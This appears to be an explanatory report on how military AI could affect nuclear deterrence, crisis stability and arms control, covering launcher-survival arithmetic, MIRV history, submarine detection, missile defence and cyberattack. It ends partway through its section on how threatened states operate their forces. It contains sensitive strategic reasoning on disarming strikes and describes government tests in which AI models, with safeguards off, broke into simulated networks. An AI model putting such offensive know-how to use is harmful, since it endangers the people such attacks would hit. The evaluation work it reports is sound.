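# Second- and third-order consequences of military AI for deterrence, crisis stability and arms control

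## Deterrence, arms control and the meaning of second- and third-order consequences

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human intelligence, such as finding missile launchers in satellite images, steering drones or proposing targets to commanders. Most writing about it covers how well the software performs and whether it should be permitted. A smaller literature covers what happens between nuclear-armed states when one of them learns that its launchers have become easier to find and responds. Most of the concepts in that literature come from the nuclear strategists of the 1950s and 1960s.

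A *first-order effect* is what a new capability does directly, such as detecting more launchers. A *second-order consequence* is how other states or organisations respond, perhaps by dispersing their launchers or building more of them. A *third-order consequence* is what those responses cause in turn, for crises, alliances, arsenals or agreements. The numbers count steps in a causal chain and do not measure importance. A second-order consequence can occur before the first-order effect, because a state that expects its rival to acquire a capability may respond years before that capability exists.

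RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* was a one-month study for the British defence and foreign ministries. Its researchers reviewed about 200 works, interviewed more than 50 officials and experts, and judged that discussion of military AI often favours immediate effects over second- and third-order consequences that may matter more in the long term. They were modest about their own ability to fill this gap, and the full report of the same title (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) lists deep uncertainty about AI's impacts among its most important findings.

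### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting by making the expected losses exceed the gains. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, now called second-strike capability, and that weapons an enemy can destroy on the ground deter very little. Many people in the 1950s believed instead that nuclear weapons deterred more or less automatically. One journalist thought that only a madman would attack a country with ten bombers and ten hydrogen bombs, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber, even in a very strong shelter at its own base, would have a chance of survival on the order of one in a million.

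On his account, a retaliatory force must meet six requirements: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters. A weapon that meets one requirement well often meets another badly. A submarine at sea, for example, is hard to find but also hard to send orders to. The enemy can work on whichever requirement looks weakest. A *counterforce* attack targets the nuclear forces themselves rather than cities or the economy, and second-strike capability lasts only as long as such an attack cannot succeed.

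Vulnerable forces carry a further danger. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up at war merely because each fears what the other fears. In a simpler version of his reasoning, a government puts its loss at F if it starts the war and at S if the other side does, where S is at least as large as F and peace counts as zero. If it believes the other side will attack with probability p, its expected loss is pS from waiting and F from striking, so striking looks better once p exceeds F/S. If a first strike brings no advantage, F equals S and nothing short of certainty justifies an attack. If striking first halves the loss, the threshold falls to one half. The rival is making the same calculation and knows that its opponent is too, so each has grounds to revise p upward. Schelling called this compounding the "multiplier" effect.

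*Crisis stability* exists when this pressure is weak, so that neither side has much incentive to strike first during a confrontation. *Arms race stability* exists when neither side has much incentive to build more or different weapons in peacetime. Together they make up strategic stability. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that war can still occur under a stable balance if one side deliberately chooses it.

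The sum above has a weakness in that it assigns peace a value of zero. Jervis observes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the early theorists largely left out how much a state values the peace it would be keeping. A government that expects to lose its allies or its hold on power if it waits may attack even though its missiles are safe. Wohlstetter had made nearly the same point about Moscow, which might at some time see not striking as riskier than striking.

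### The aims of arms control

If both sides would lose from a war that neither wants, they share an interest in arranging their forces to prevent it. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on this idea. They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, gives much the same list and describes arms control as an extension of strategy toward collaboration with potential enemies. Reducing the number of weapons is not one of the aims, and it may or may not help achieve them.

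Schelling thought that a limit on numbers could even do harm, and his example in *The strategy of conflict* is a ceiling on missiles. Some invented figures show why. Suppose each side has the same number of single-warhead missiles, and each missile has an even chance of destroying the enemy missile it targets. With 100 missiles a side, about 50 survive a first strike; with 1,000 a side, about 500 do. If convincing retaliation takes 200 missiles, the lower ceiling is more dangerous because it leaves too few.

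Judging whether a measure is good therefore requires strategic analysis, and that analysis goes out of date. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, imagines a satellite that both sides welcome because it gives warning of attack. A year later, the same satellite turns out to be an excellent targeting aid for the attacker, so a measure that was beneficial has become harmful.

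Many people never accepted the shared-interest premise. Advocates of counterforce replied that the United States also had to protect Western Europe, and that an American threat to start a nuclear war over Berlin would not be credible if both superpowers' arsenals were invulnerable. Jervis answers that any fighting between nuclear powers may escape control, so even a limited response carries some risk of catastrophe and therefore deters. He concedes more to the critics who held that aggressive states cause wars. The war of 1914 may have resulted from too little reassurance, but the war of 1939 resulted from too little threat, and these problems require opposite remedies.

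### Missile defence and multiple warheads

The best-known chain of this kind began with the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a network of radars and interceptor rockets meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Its first-order effect, if it works, is to stop some of the enemy's warheads. Because that includes warheads fired in retaliation, a system that looks purely defensive weakens the other side's second strike.

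Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, expected the second-order consequence. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he warned that an American ABM system would force the Soviet Union to add offensive weapons and leave the United States no safer. In June 1967 he explained this over lunch to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021). In a speech that September, excerpted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014), he gave the mechanism its lasting name, the "action-reaction phenomenon", but also announced that the United States would deploy an ABM system. Halperin, who later studied the decision, found the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looked for the explanation in bureaucratic and domestic politics.

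The United States was also reacting to the Soviet Union, which was building interceptors around Moscow. The cheapest way past an interceptor is to send more objects than it can hit. American work on decoys and similar aids sped up in 1961 alongside new intelligence estimates of Soviet defences, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. The more lasting answer was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), one of several warheads that a single missile carries and releases toward separate targets. The US Air Force deployed the Minuteman III, which carried three MIRVs, in 1970. The navy followed in 1971 with the Poseidon, which could carry up to 14.

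MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, made missile silos easier and more rewarding to attack. Green and Long, in a chapter for the Stimson Center, note that an attacker needs more than one warhead to be confident of destroying a hardened silo. If it needs two, and both sides have the same number of single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and disarms itself faster than its victim. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can threaten five silos. Each silo is also a more valuable target, since two warheads may now destroy ten. Such an attack also requires accurate warheads, and over the same years the radius within which half of a missile's warheads land shrank from more than a nautical mile to less than a hundred metres.

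The third-order consequence was that each country had more to gain from using its land-based missiles first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* puts both countries at roughly 2,200 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles in 1975. By 1980 the American figure was unchanged, while the Soviet figure had risen to 5,630. Western analysts thought the largest Soviet missiles could destroy 65 to 80 percent of American silos, using two warheads on each, and have more than 1,000 warheads left over.

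In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two ABM sites, later reduced to one. They hoped that limiting missile defences would remove the reason for the offensive buildup those defences prompted. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that summer that multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) had begun as a hedge against missile defence and that the treaty reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. But the companion agreement on offensive forces did not limit MIRVs, to compensate the United States for the Soviet lead in launchers. Because the agreement did cap launchers, it gave both sides a further reason to put more warheads on each one.

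The link from missile defence to MIRVs is the most doubtful part of this story. Wohlstetter denied it outright in 1969 testimony quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*. He argued that a cluster of warheads falling together is enough to swamp a defence, and that the only reason to aim them separately is to hit separate targets. An official history, which the government released to the National Security Archive in 1997 and which is described in the Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, gives this some support. It dates the concept to 1962, ties it to a growing list of Soviet targets, and records that officials widely discussed its value for a first strike. James Schlesinger, defense secretary in 1974, told the Senate that without a Soviet ABM the United States would not deploy MIRVs at all. But the treaty had by then held Soviet defences to a token level, and the United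 States still went on to field 550 Minuteman IIIs and improve their accuracy. The need to hedge against Soviet cheating explains continued research better than it explains deployment on that scale. Krepon concludes on Arms Control Wonk (2016) that the main causes were the Soviet challenge and the appeal of counterforce targeting. Missile defence seems to have provided one motive for MIRVs and a good part of their public justification, but the United States would probably have deployed them anyway.

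Historians also disagree about why Washington wanted to be able to destroy silos. Some point to hawkish politicians, contractors and an air force that preferred offensive plans. Green and Long think this explanation is overstated. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, at first disliked replacing large warheads with several small ones, and parts of the air force accepted the change only when they had no hope of getting a bigger Minuteman fleet. Green and Long think successive administrations pursued counterforce because they believed the nuclear balance would influence Moscow and the allies.

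Even the purpose of the treaty is in dispute. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that American officials who supported the same limits wanted different things from them. The State Department saw missile defence as inherently destabilising and wanted to eliminate it permanently. The Pentagon's leaders believed that American ABM technology was better and wanted to exploit it, but in August 1969 the first phase of their system passed the Senate only with the vice president's casting vote. They then backed tight limits to hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund, and insisted on a withdrawal clause so that the United States could leave later. Much less is known about Soviet motives because few Soviet documents are available. This weakens any action-reaction account, since half of it concerns what Moscow was reacting to.

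### Capability, belief and routine

The dispute over MIRVs is partly about how one state's actions have consequences for another. Sometimes the consequences come from *real capability*. Once Soviet warheads could destroy hardened silos, American planners faced a changed situation regardless of what anyone thought or said.

Often a state's belief about a rival's capability is enough to influence its decisions. In the 1960s American intelligence watched the Soviet Union build an interceptor network known as the Tallinn system, which turned out to be a defence against aircraft rather than missiles. In 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, was still telling Congress that the interceptors might be converted for use against missiles, and he offered this as a reason for multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). States can also underestimate a capability. Horowitz describes a life cycle in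 which users first expect more of a technology than it can deliver and later, after disappointments, trust it less than it deserves. Rivals have even less information than users with which to judge the technology.

*An organisation's routines* can also be a source of danger. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints, Schelling describes how railways and army reserves combined in 1914 into a mobilisation that was difficult and dangerous to stop once under way. The timetable created this danger even if everyone understood what trains could do. Launch on warning, the practice of firing on sensor evidence before an attack lands, is a similar nuclear routine. Leaders can also lose control of routines. Jervis recalls that during the Cuban Missile Crisis a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 aircraft against Moscow's wishes.

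The three are easily confused in practice, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Inspection could have shown what the Tallinn system was, for example, but it would not have slowed a mobilisation.

### Why AI is harder to trace than an interceptor

Unlike AI, an ABM system has a location, a main purpose, large radars and launchers that a satellite can count. Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, follows the British government in treating AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, comparable to the combustion engine or the semiconductor. AI's effect on deterrence therefore depends on the application, just as the engine's effect differs between trucks, tanks and bombers.

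A single advance can start many chains of consequences at once, and they may work against each other. For example, software that helps one state find mobile launchers may help another design the decoys that hide them. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, treats AI as acting on four military competitions together, and advises American forces to look for uses that favour mass, deception, delegated command and resilience against cyberattack. Much of the innovation also happens in private companies for commercial reasons, as the RAND study stresses, so a rival cannot infer military intent from it as it could from an interceptor site. The effect of the software is also hard to separate from that of the sensors and missiles it is attached to. Horowitz says that the evidence for an empirical assessment in the nuclear field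 does not yet exist.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is looking for substitutes for treaties such as New START, which expired in February 2026. It argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on any individual model (Perry World House, 2026). Armies need time to change their training and doctrine, so on this view how quickly they adopt AI matters more than how quickly it is invented. If so, the chains of consequences may unfold slowly enough for governments to intervene. But armies that adopt AI slowly may still adopt it badly. Researchers at the Australian National University, in a submission to the United Nations, warn that AI may worsen existing faults in how organisations decide whether to go to war.

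Analysts can therefore usefully analyze only a particular application used by a particular actor, such as a program that searches radar images for one country's mobile missiles. They can ask whether the program works, who believes it works, and what the owner of the missiles will do.

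## Whether AI can find, disable or intercept a retaliatory force

AI bears most directly on second-strike capability where it might help one state disarm another. An attacker can try to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they launch, cut the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these routes in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours and think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) argues that cheap AI-designed hardware could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s for a country with a large AI lead. The two sides agree about much of the physics and disagree mainly about cost and time.

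### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a state has N mobile missile launchers. An attacker finds each one with probability f and destroys each one it finds with probability k. On average, N(1 − fk) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is (fk)^N. With 100 launchers, the results are as follows.

| f and k, each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
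|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | below one in a billion |
| 0.99 | about 2 | about 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | about 82% |

An attacker that finds nine launchers in ten, and destroys nine in ten of those, has a formidable military capability but practically no chance of escaping retaliation. For a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, it would need an fk of about 0.999, which means failing to find or destroy only about one launcher in a thousand.

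The assumption of independence is probably false, because the launchers share a design, their crews learn the same ways of hiding, and the attacker looks for all of them with the same satellites and software. In the extreme case, the attack has a 0.81 probability of destroying all 100 launchers and a 0.19 probability of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still 19, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from less than one in a billion to 81 percent. Correlation can therefore help an attacker greatly, but if the attack fails, the attacker faces the whole force.

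An unknown weakness is worse for the attacker. Suppose the attacker's tests justify 0.99 for both f and k, but there is a 10 percent chance that the defender has a trick that cuts f to one half. The average number of surviving launchers rises from 2 to about 7, and if the trick exists, about 50 survive. Peacetime tests cannot rule this out, because the defender has reason to save its best tricks for a war. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and she doubts that the president would simply believe it.

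How many surviving weapons an attacker could accept is a political question. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists willingness to lose "a city or two" among the factors that decide whether a strike is possible. A government willing to accept that loss could attack even if its strike would fall well short of destroying every weapon.

### Silos and accuracy

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for years that all three protections are weakening. Their 2017 paper, *The New Era of Counterforce*, combines unclassified models of weapons effects with a geographical analysis of what modern sensors can see. Their best-known numbers concern missile silos. Attackers already know where silos are, so f is 1 and the outcome of an attack on them depends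 on k.

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the researchers' summary of their own study, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017. Inside Science, which described the study before publication, gave the 2017 figure as 80 percent. By either estimate, the warhead had become effective against silos.

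Lieber and Press write that a plausible strike could now eliminate a force of 200 silos. By the survival formula, one warhead per silo would have left about 182 silos intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 at a 90 percent success rate. Two warheads per silo would leave about 2 at that rate, if they succeed or fail independently. On the same assumption, even ten per silo would have left about 78 in 1985.

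In practice, a second warhead aimed at the same silo would have helped even less, because a warhead that explodes near a silo without destroying it can destroy or deflect the next one to arrive. Planners call this fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains how accuracy removes most of this problem. In the Lieber and Press model, modern warheads sometimes fail in flight but do not miss, so the first warhead either destroys the silo or fails before reaching it and leaves the way clear for the second.

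Accuracy also permits smaller explosions. A low-yield warhead can destroy a silo if it detonates close to it, and it produces little fallout if the detonation is high enough. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce the deaths from a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands. He regards it as a way past the taboo on nuclear use, one of six reasons he gives why nobody has attempted such a strike.

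Silos have become more vulnerable mainly because of better missile guidance and more precise navigation on submarines, and AI had little to do with either. A state that depends on silos can respond by changing its procedures to launch on warning, but this carries its own dangers. AI matters more against mobile weapons, because the difficulty there is finding them.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. Crews hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved, and they produce more images and intercepted signals than human analysts can review.

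Machine learning is well suited to sorting that material. Winter-Levy points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an American developer has pictures to train on, along with published details of the launchers' weight and speed. The software would help an attacker a great deal just by shrinking the area to search and then bombard, even if it could not pinpoint each launcher.

A delay between a sighting and a strike, however, helps a mobile launcher survive. A launcher that drives at 40 km/h for 15 minutes can get 10 km away, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after 30 minutes it is more than 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller, but they do not change the pattern. If one warhead could destroy any launcher within 5 km (an invented figure), it would take seven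 warheads to cover the 15-minute circle and 700 to do so for 100 launchers.

AI can shorten the time analysts spend reading images and passing on coordinates, but it can do little to shorten the missile's flight time. Pimpale's example of a fast weapon is a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path, which covers 2,000 km in about ten minutes. In that time, the launcher could move anywhere within an area of 140 square kilometres, and the attacker would still need four warheads for each launcher.

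Horowitz's main objection to the idea that AI surveillance will expose mobile launchers is that the attacker has to follow all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons, and strike before they move. Knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough. He thinks that assuming a system can track and strike continuously puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies, especially when the other side is actively hiding its launchers.

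Nuclear weapons can destroy a target despite some error in its estimated location. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, compare the most powerful American conventional bomb, which explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the weakest nuclear weapon in the arsenal, at roughly 300 tons. Since blast radius grows with about the cube root of the yield, the nuclear weapon's radius is around four times as large. The larger radius helps against a launcher that has moved a few hundred metres, but not against one that has moved ten kilometres.

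The defender's countermeasures are mostly cheap. The defender can stretch netting over roads, build decoys, or drive its launchers faster. Doubling their speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover. Decoys can defeat even perfect surveillance if the attacker's software cannot tell them from real launchers. If the defender has 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys, an attacker that sees all 500 vehicles but has only enough warheads to strike 300 would still leave about 40 real launchers intact. In a crisis the defender could also attack the surveillance satellites, though Lalwani calls this provocative and thinks it unlikely in peacetime.

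The exposure of mobile missiles also depends on geography. Lieber and Press analysed how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could watch, and the result suggested that its mobile missiles were very exposed. They say in a footnote, which Ludvik points out, that the findings do not carry over directly to Russia or China, which are far bigger. Better sensors may therefore seriously endanger the missiles of a small country with few roads while making little difference to a large country.

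Pimpale has a good answer to much of this. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, where they are as easy to target as silos. Tracking the launchers therefore hardly matters if the attack comes without warning. The attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else quickly. Pimpale considers this the most technically feasible kind of disarming strike.

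A surprise attack in peacetime also has the least obvious motive, because a government would have to choose nuclear war without being frightened into it. The mutual fear that Schelling described is strongest in a crisis, when the launchers are likely to have left their garrisons. Ludvik finds that stronger powers have several times considered disarming a small nuclear rival, but none of the crises he reviews ended in such a strike. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography.

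### Submarines

Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean bends and distorts it. Submarines are also very quiet, and shipping has made the sea noisier. Winter-Levy says submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew could hear the other.

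AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A program might detect a pattern that no analyst would notice across sonar recordings, the small magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes, and radar images of a faint wake on the surface. The US Office of Naval Research has worked on this through Task Force Ocean, which, according to Horowitz, sought to build large collections of ocean data and use machine learning to track submarines better than humans can.

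Pimpale suggests that large satellite constellations could also help find submarines. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake under certain conditions, by day or night and in any weather. Satellites that send pulses of laser light into the water could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. He accepts that both methods give only momentary positions, so an attacker would need underwater drones to follow a submarine.

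Horowitz doubts that underwater drones can find submarines. The drones have to be quiet and stay out for a long time, but their size limits their power supply, and water makes it hard for them to report what they find. He thinks that even watching British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve first. Pimpale replies that AI research will make drones more autonomous. This answers only part of the objection, since a fully autonomous drone would still need power and a way to communicate.

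The defender can jam sensors, sabotage those in contested waters, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also use their own sensor networks to guard the nearby waters where their submarines usually operate. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

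The Cold War is the best evidence that submarines can become vulnerable. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine on deployment. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy was better at trailing submarines than most people realise, but denies that it was ever good enough for a disarming strike. As Ludvik points out, secrecy forced Lieber and Press to use data on Soviet submarines, which do not establish how vulnerable submarines are now.

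The odds of destroying the whole force also change for submarines because there are so few. If four are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each, it sinks all four about 66 percent of the time, which is far better than its odds against 100 launchers. But in the other third of cases, at least one submarine survives and can strike the attacker's cities, and Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

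### Command networks

A state that cannot destroy its rival's weapons might still stop them from receiving orders. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, early-warning radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, and the communications that connect leaders to the forces. AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts and to aim weapons at satellites or aircraft. It would not help against the deepest bunkers, which lie about 700 metres underground, because an attacker already knows where they are but cannot destroy them.

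Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference and the hardest to assess. Offensive skill has improved quickly. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

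Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a test network called Zero Energy, which imitated that of a company doing sensitive research. It had separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and intrusion-detection software on each machine. The AI models started on a machine with access to the network but no login for its domains, and had to obtain the stored password code of the research domain's chief administrator. They formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

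This is impressive evidence of general skill at breaking into networks, but several features of the test made the task easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A router configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In another test, on real software and hardware, the older of the two successful models showed clear limits, solving 39 percent of the "Hard" problems and none of the "Elite" ones (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

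A nuclear command network differs from Zero Energy in more than its level of protection. The simulated company ran on ordinary Windows systems that the models could study as they went, and they won by obtaining one password code. An attacker on a nuclear network has to block every path an order could take at the same time, and keep them all blocked long enough to prevent retaliation. Those paths use different software and radio frequencies, and some may not be digital. If an attacker experimented on a live nuclear network for fifteen hours, its operators would have that long to notice, and they might interpret the intrusion as the first stage of a nuclear attack.

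The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target. It has to test its malware on a copy of the network, and the copy's accuracy depends on the intelligence the attacker has gathered. Even a perfect test record would leave doubt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but that record is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of around one in five. Establishing a success rate of 0.99 would take hundreds of successful rehearsals, and the result would apply only to the copy.

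The two camps nearly agree on cyberattacks. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a launch-on-warning system outright but could confuse or delay its operators. Winter-Levy also expects a cyberattack to delay a response at most. Even a few minutes could matter, though. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response, and that missiles from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than 10. That gap could be decisive for a force made up of silos, but it matters much less for submarines at sea, because their crews can wait.

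Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", with the prime minister's instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. In most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. An attacker that cut off communications from its enemy's capital would have to consider that doing so might trigger retaliation.

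### Missile defence

Interception is the attacker's last chance to prevent retaliation, and Pimpale's scenario depends entirely on it. Missile defences can make up for an imperfect strike. If the attacker finds and destroys launchers with f = k = 0.9, and each survivor fires one warhead, nineteen warheads are launched. If the defence stops each with a probability of 90 percent, about two get through, and the chance that none does is about 15 percent. This defence helps the attacker roughly as much as raising both f and k to 0.99 would.

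Existing missile defences fall far short of what is needed to intercept a retaliatory force. A defence of the United States has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If the operators fire four at every warhead, they can engage 11 warheads and have about a 63 percent chance of stopping all of them. One submarine could launch many times 11 warheads. Stopping 200 with better than 90 percent confidence would take about ten interceptors per warhead, or 2,000 in all, even if every shot were independent and the enemy used no decoys.

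Because of decoys, interceptor shots do not fail independently of one another. A light balloon travels through space on the same path as a warhead, and if the defence cannot tell them apart, it wastes interceptors on balloons throughout the attack. Machine learning could help distinguish them by comparing data from several sensors. It could also predict trajectories better, and AI-assisted research might produce lighter and more agile interceptors. But software that identifies decoys has to learn from examples of them, which the enemy hides. Winter-Levy suggests that a rival could even add false features to its missile tests to corrupt the data that American sensors collect.

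An attacker could also get around even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles. Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would approach a coast underwater.

Pimpale imagines solving this with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, an enlarged version of an abandoned American plan from the 1980s. He sees the current Golden Dome programme as a start. The number has to be so large partly because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off.

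### Whether cheap hardware changes the answer

Pimpale does not dispute that these projects are beyond any country's means today, but he argues that the obstacle is cost and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles easily wins the competition. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage reverses. The rival can add more silos and launchers, but each costs more than the weapon that defeats it.

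He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that prices could fall so far. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this is intellectual work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to making and launching the product, including welding, assembly and materials.

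These figures do not quite support a tenfold fall in cost. If AI eliminated the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three, so a tenfold fall also requires most of the production cost to disappear. Pimpale argues that production costs could fall too, because many components are expensive for the same reason as the rocket. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand, because the maker has to recover research and testing costs from a small number of sales. He also expects larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances raise the price. These arguments make a large fall in cost plausible, but the tenfold figure remains a guess.

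Even at a tenth of the price, a country would still have to build, launch and test the constellation. Pimpale estimates that going from a sufficient AI lead to a usable capability could take two to five years, though he concedes that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. AISI found in 2026 that, in cyberattack, models anyone can download trailed the best models by less than the six to ten months it had measured the year before, though it warned that this might not hold for the newest advances. Unless the gap widens a great deal, the rival will have similar design tools well before the constellation is complete. Pimpale thinks it may widen, because governments will stop companies from leaking research and because a leading AI will speed up its own development.

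Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that the defender does not need to match the attacker's AI, because it can use old technology such as nets, decoys and faster trucks. The defender needs only one part of its force to survive, while the attacker has to succeed against silos, launchers, submarines and command posts within the same few minutes. Missile defences also take years to build, and rivals will watch the work and adapt.

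Their case weakens if progress is very sudden. They acknowledge that states adapt at different speeds and that one side could gain a temporary advantage, as happened against Soviet submarines. Lalwani says a very fast takeoff in AI capabilities could change the calculation. The software may arrive before the mid-2030s, given how far AI cyber skills advanced between April and December 2026, but the hardware gives more reason to doubt a sudden change. On present evidence, a large power with submarines at sea will probably keep its second strike, while a small power with a few launchers and a limited road network is at greater risk of losing it.

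### When belief is enough

An attacker and its potential victim can use the same arithmetic and reach very different thresholds for action. With 100 launchers, an attacker that wants a 90 percent chance of destroying them all needs fk, the probability of finding and destroying each launcher, to be about 0.999. If the victim believes it needs 20 surviving launchers to deter, it has reason for alarm once fk exceeds 0.8. Between those values, an attack would be reckless, but the victim would still have good reason to change its forces.

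The victim also has to guess fk. Its rival keeps the performance of its sensors secret, and the victim would have little reason to believe a promise that the software works poorly. Inspectors could not easily confirm that the rival has no tracking algorithm. Cautious planners will therefore tend to assume that the algorithm is good.

Horowitz argues that a nuclear power that loses confidence in its launchers or submarines could feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, before its rival can attack the forces it has found. Pimpale, who thinks the danger is real, expects the effects to begin well before anyone finishes the hardware. States that fear for their deterrent would expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, and look for ways to attack their rivals' satellites and AI industries. These responses would be just as dangerous if the rival's system turned out not to work.

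## How threatened states change the way they operate nuclear forces

A government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike can build more weapons, but it can change how it operates its existing ones within days, while a new submarine takes years. It can move launchers out of garrison, keep missiles closer to firing, or change who may order a launch and on what evidence. All of these measures help preserve its ability to retaliate after some kinds of attack, but most also create another way for nuclear war to start.

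### The options and their dangers

| Option | Danger it reduces | Danger it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers | A surprise attack destroys them in garrison | The rival takes the movement for preparation to attack; crews become harder to guard and to reach with orders |
| Hide launchers | Sensors find them one by one | The rival cannot count them and assumes the worst |
| Deploy decoys | The attacker has enough warheads for every target | The rival buys more warheads and better sensors |
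| Raise alert levels | An attack lands before crews can ready their missiles | Accidents become likelier, and the rival raises its own alert |
| Launch on warning | Accurate warheads destroy missiles in their silos | Leaders fire at a false alarm |
| Delegate launch authority in advance | The death of the leaders prevents retaliation | An officer launches by mistake or without good cause |
| Automate part of retaliation | Nobody is left who can or will launch | A software fault or an intruder starts a war that nobody stops |

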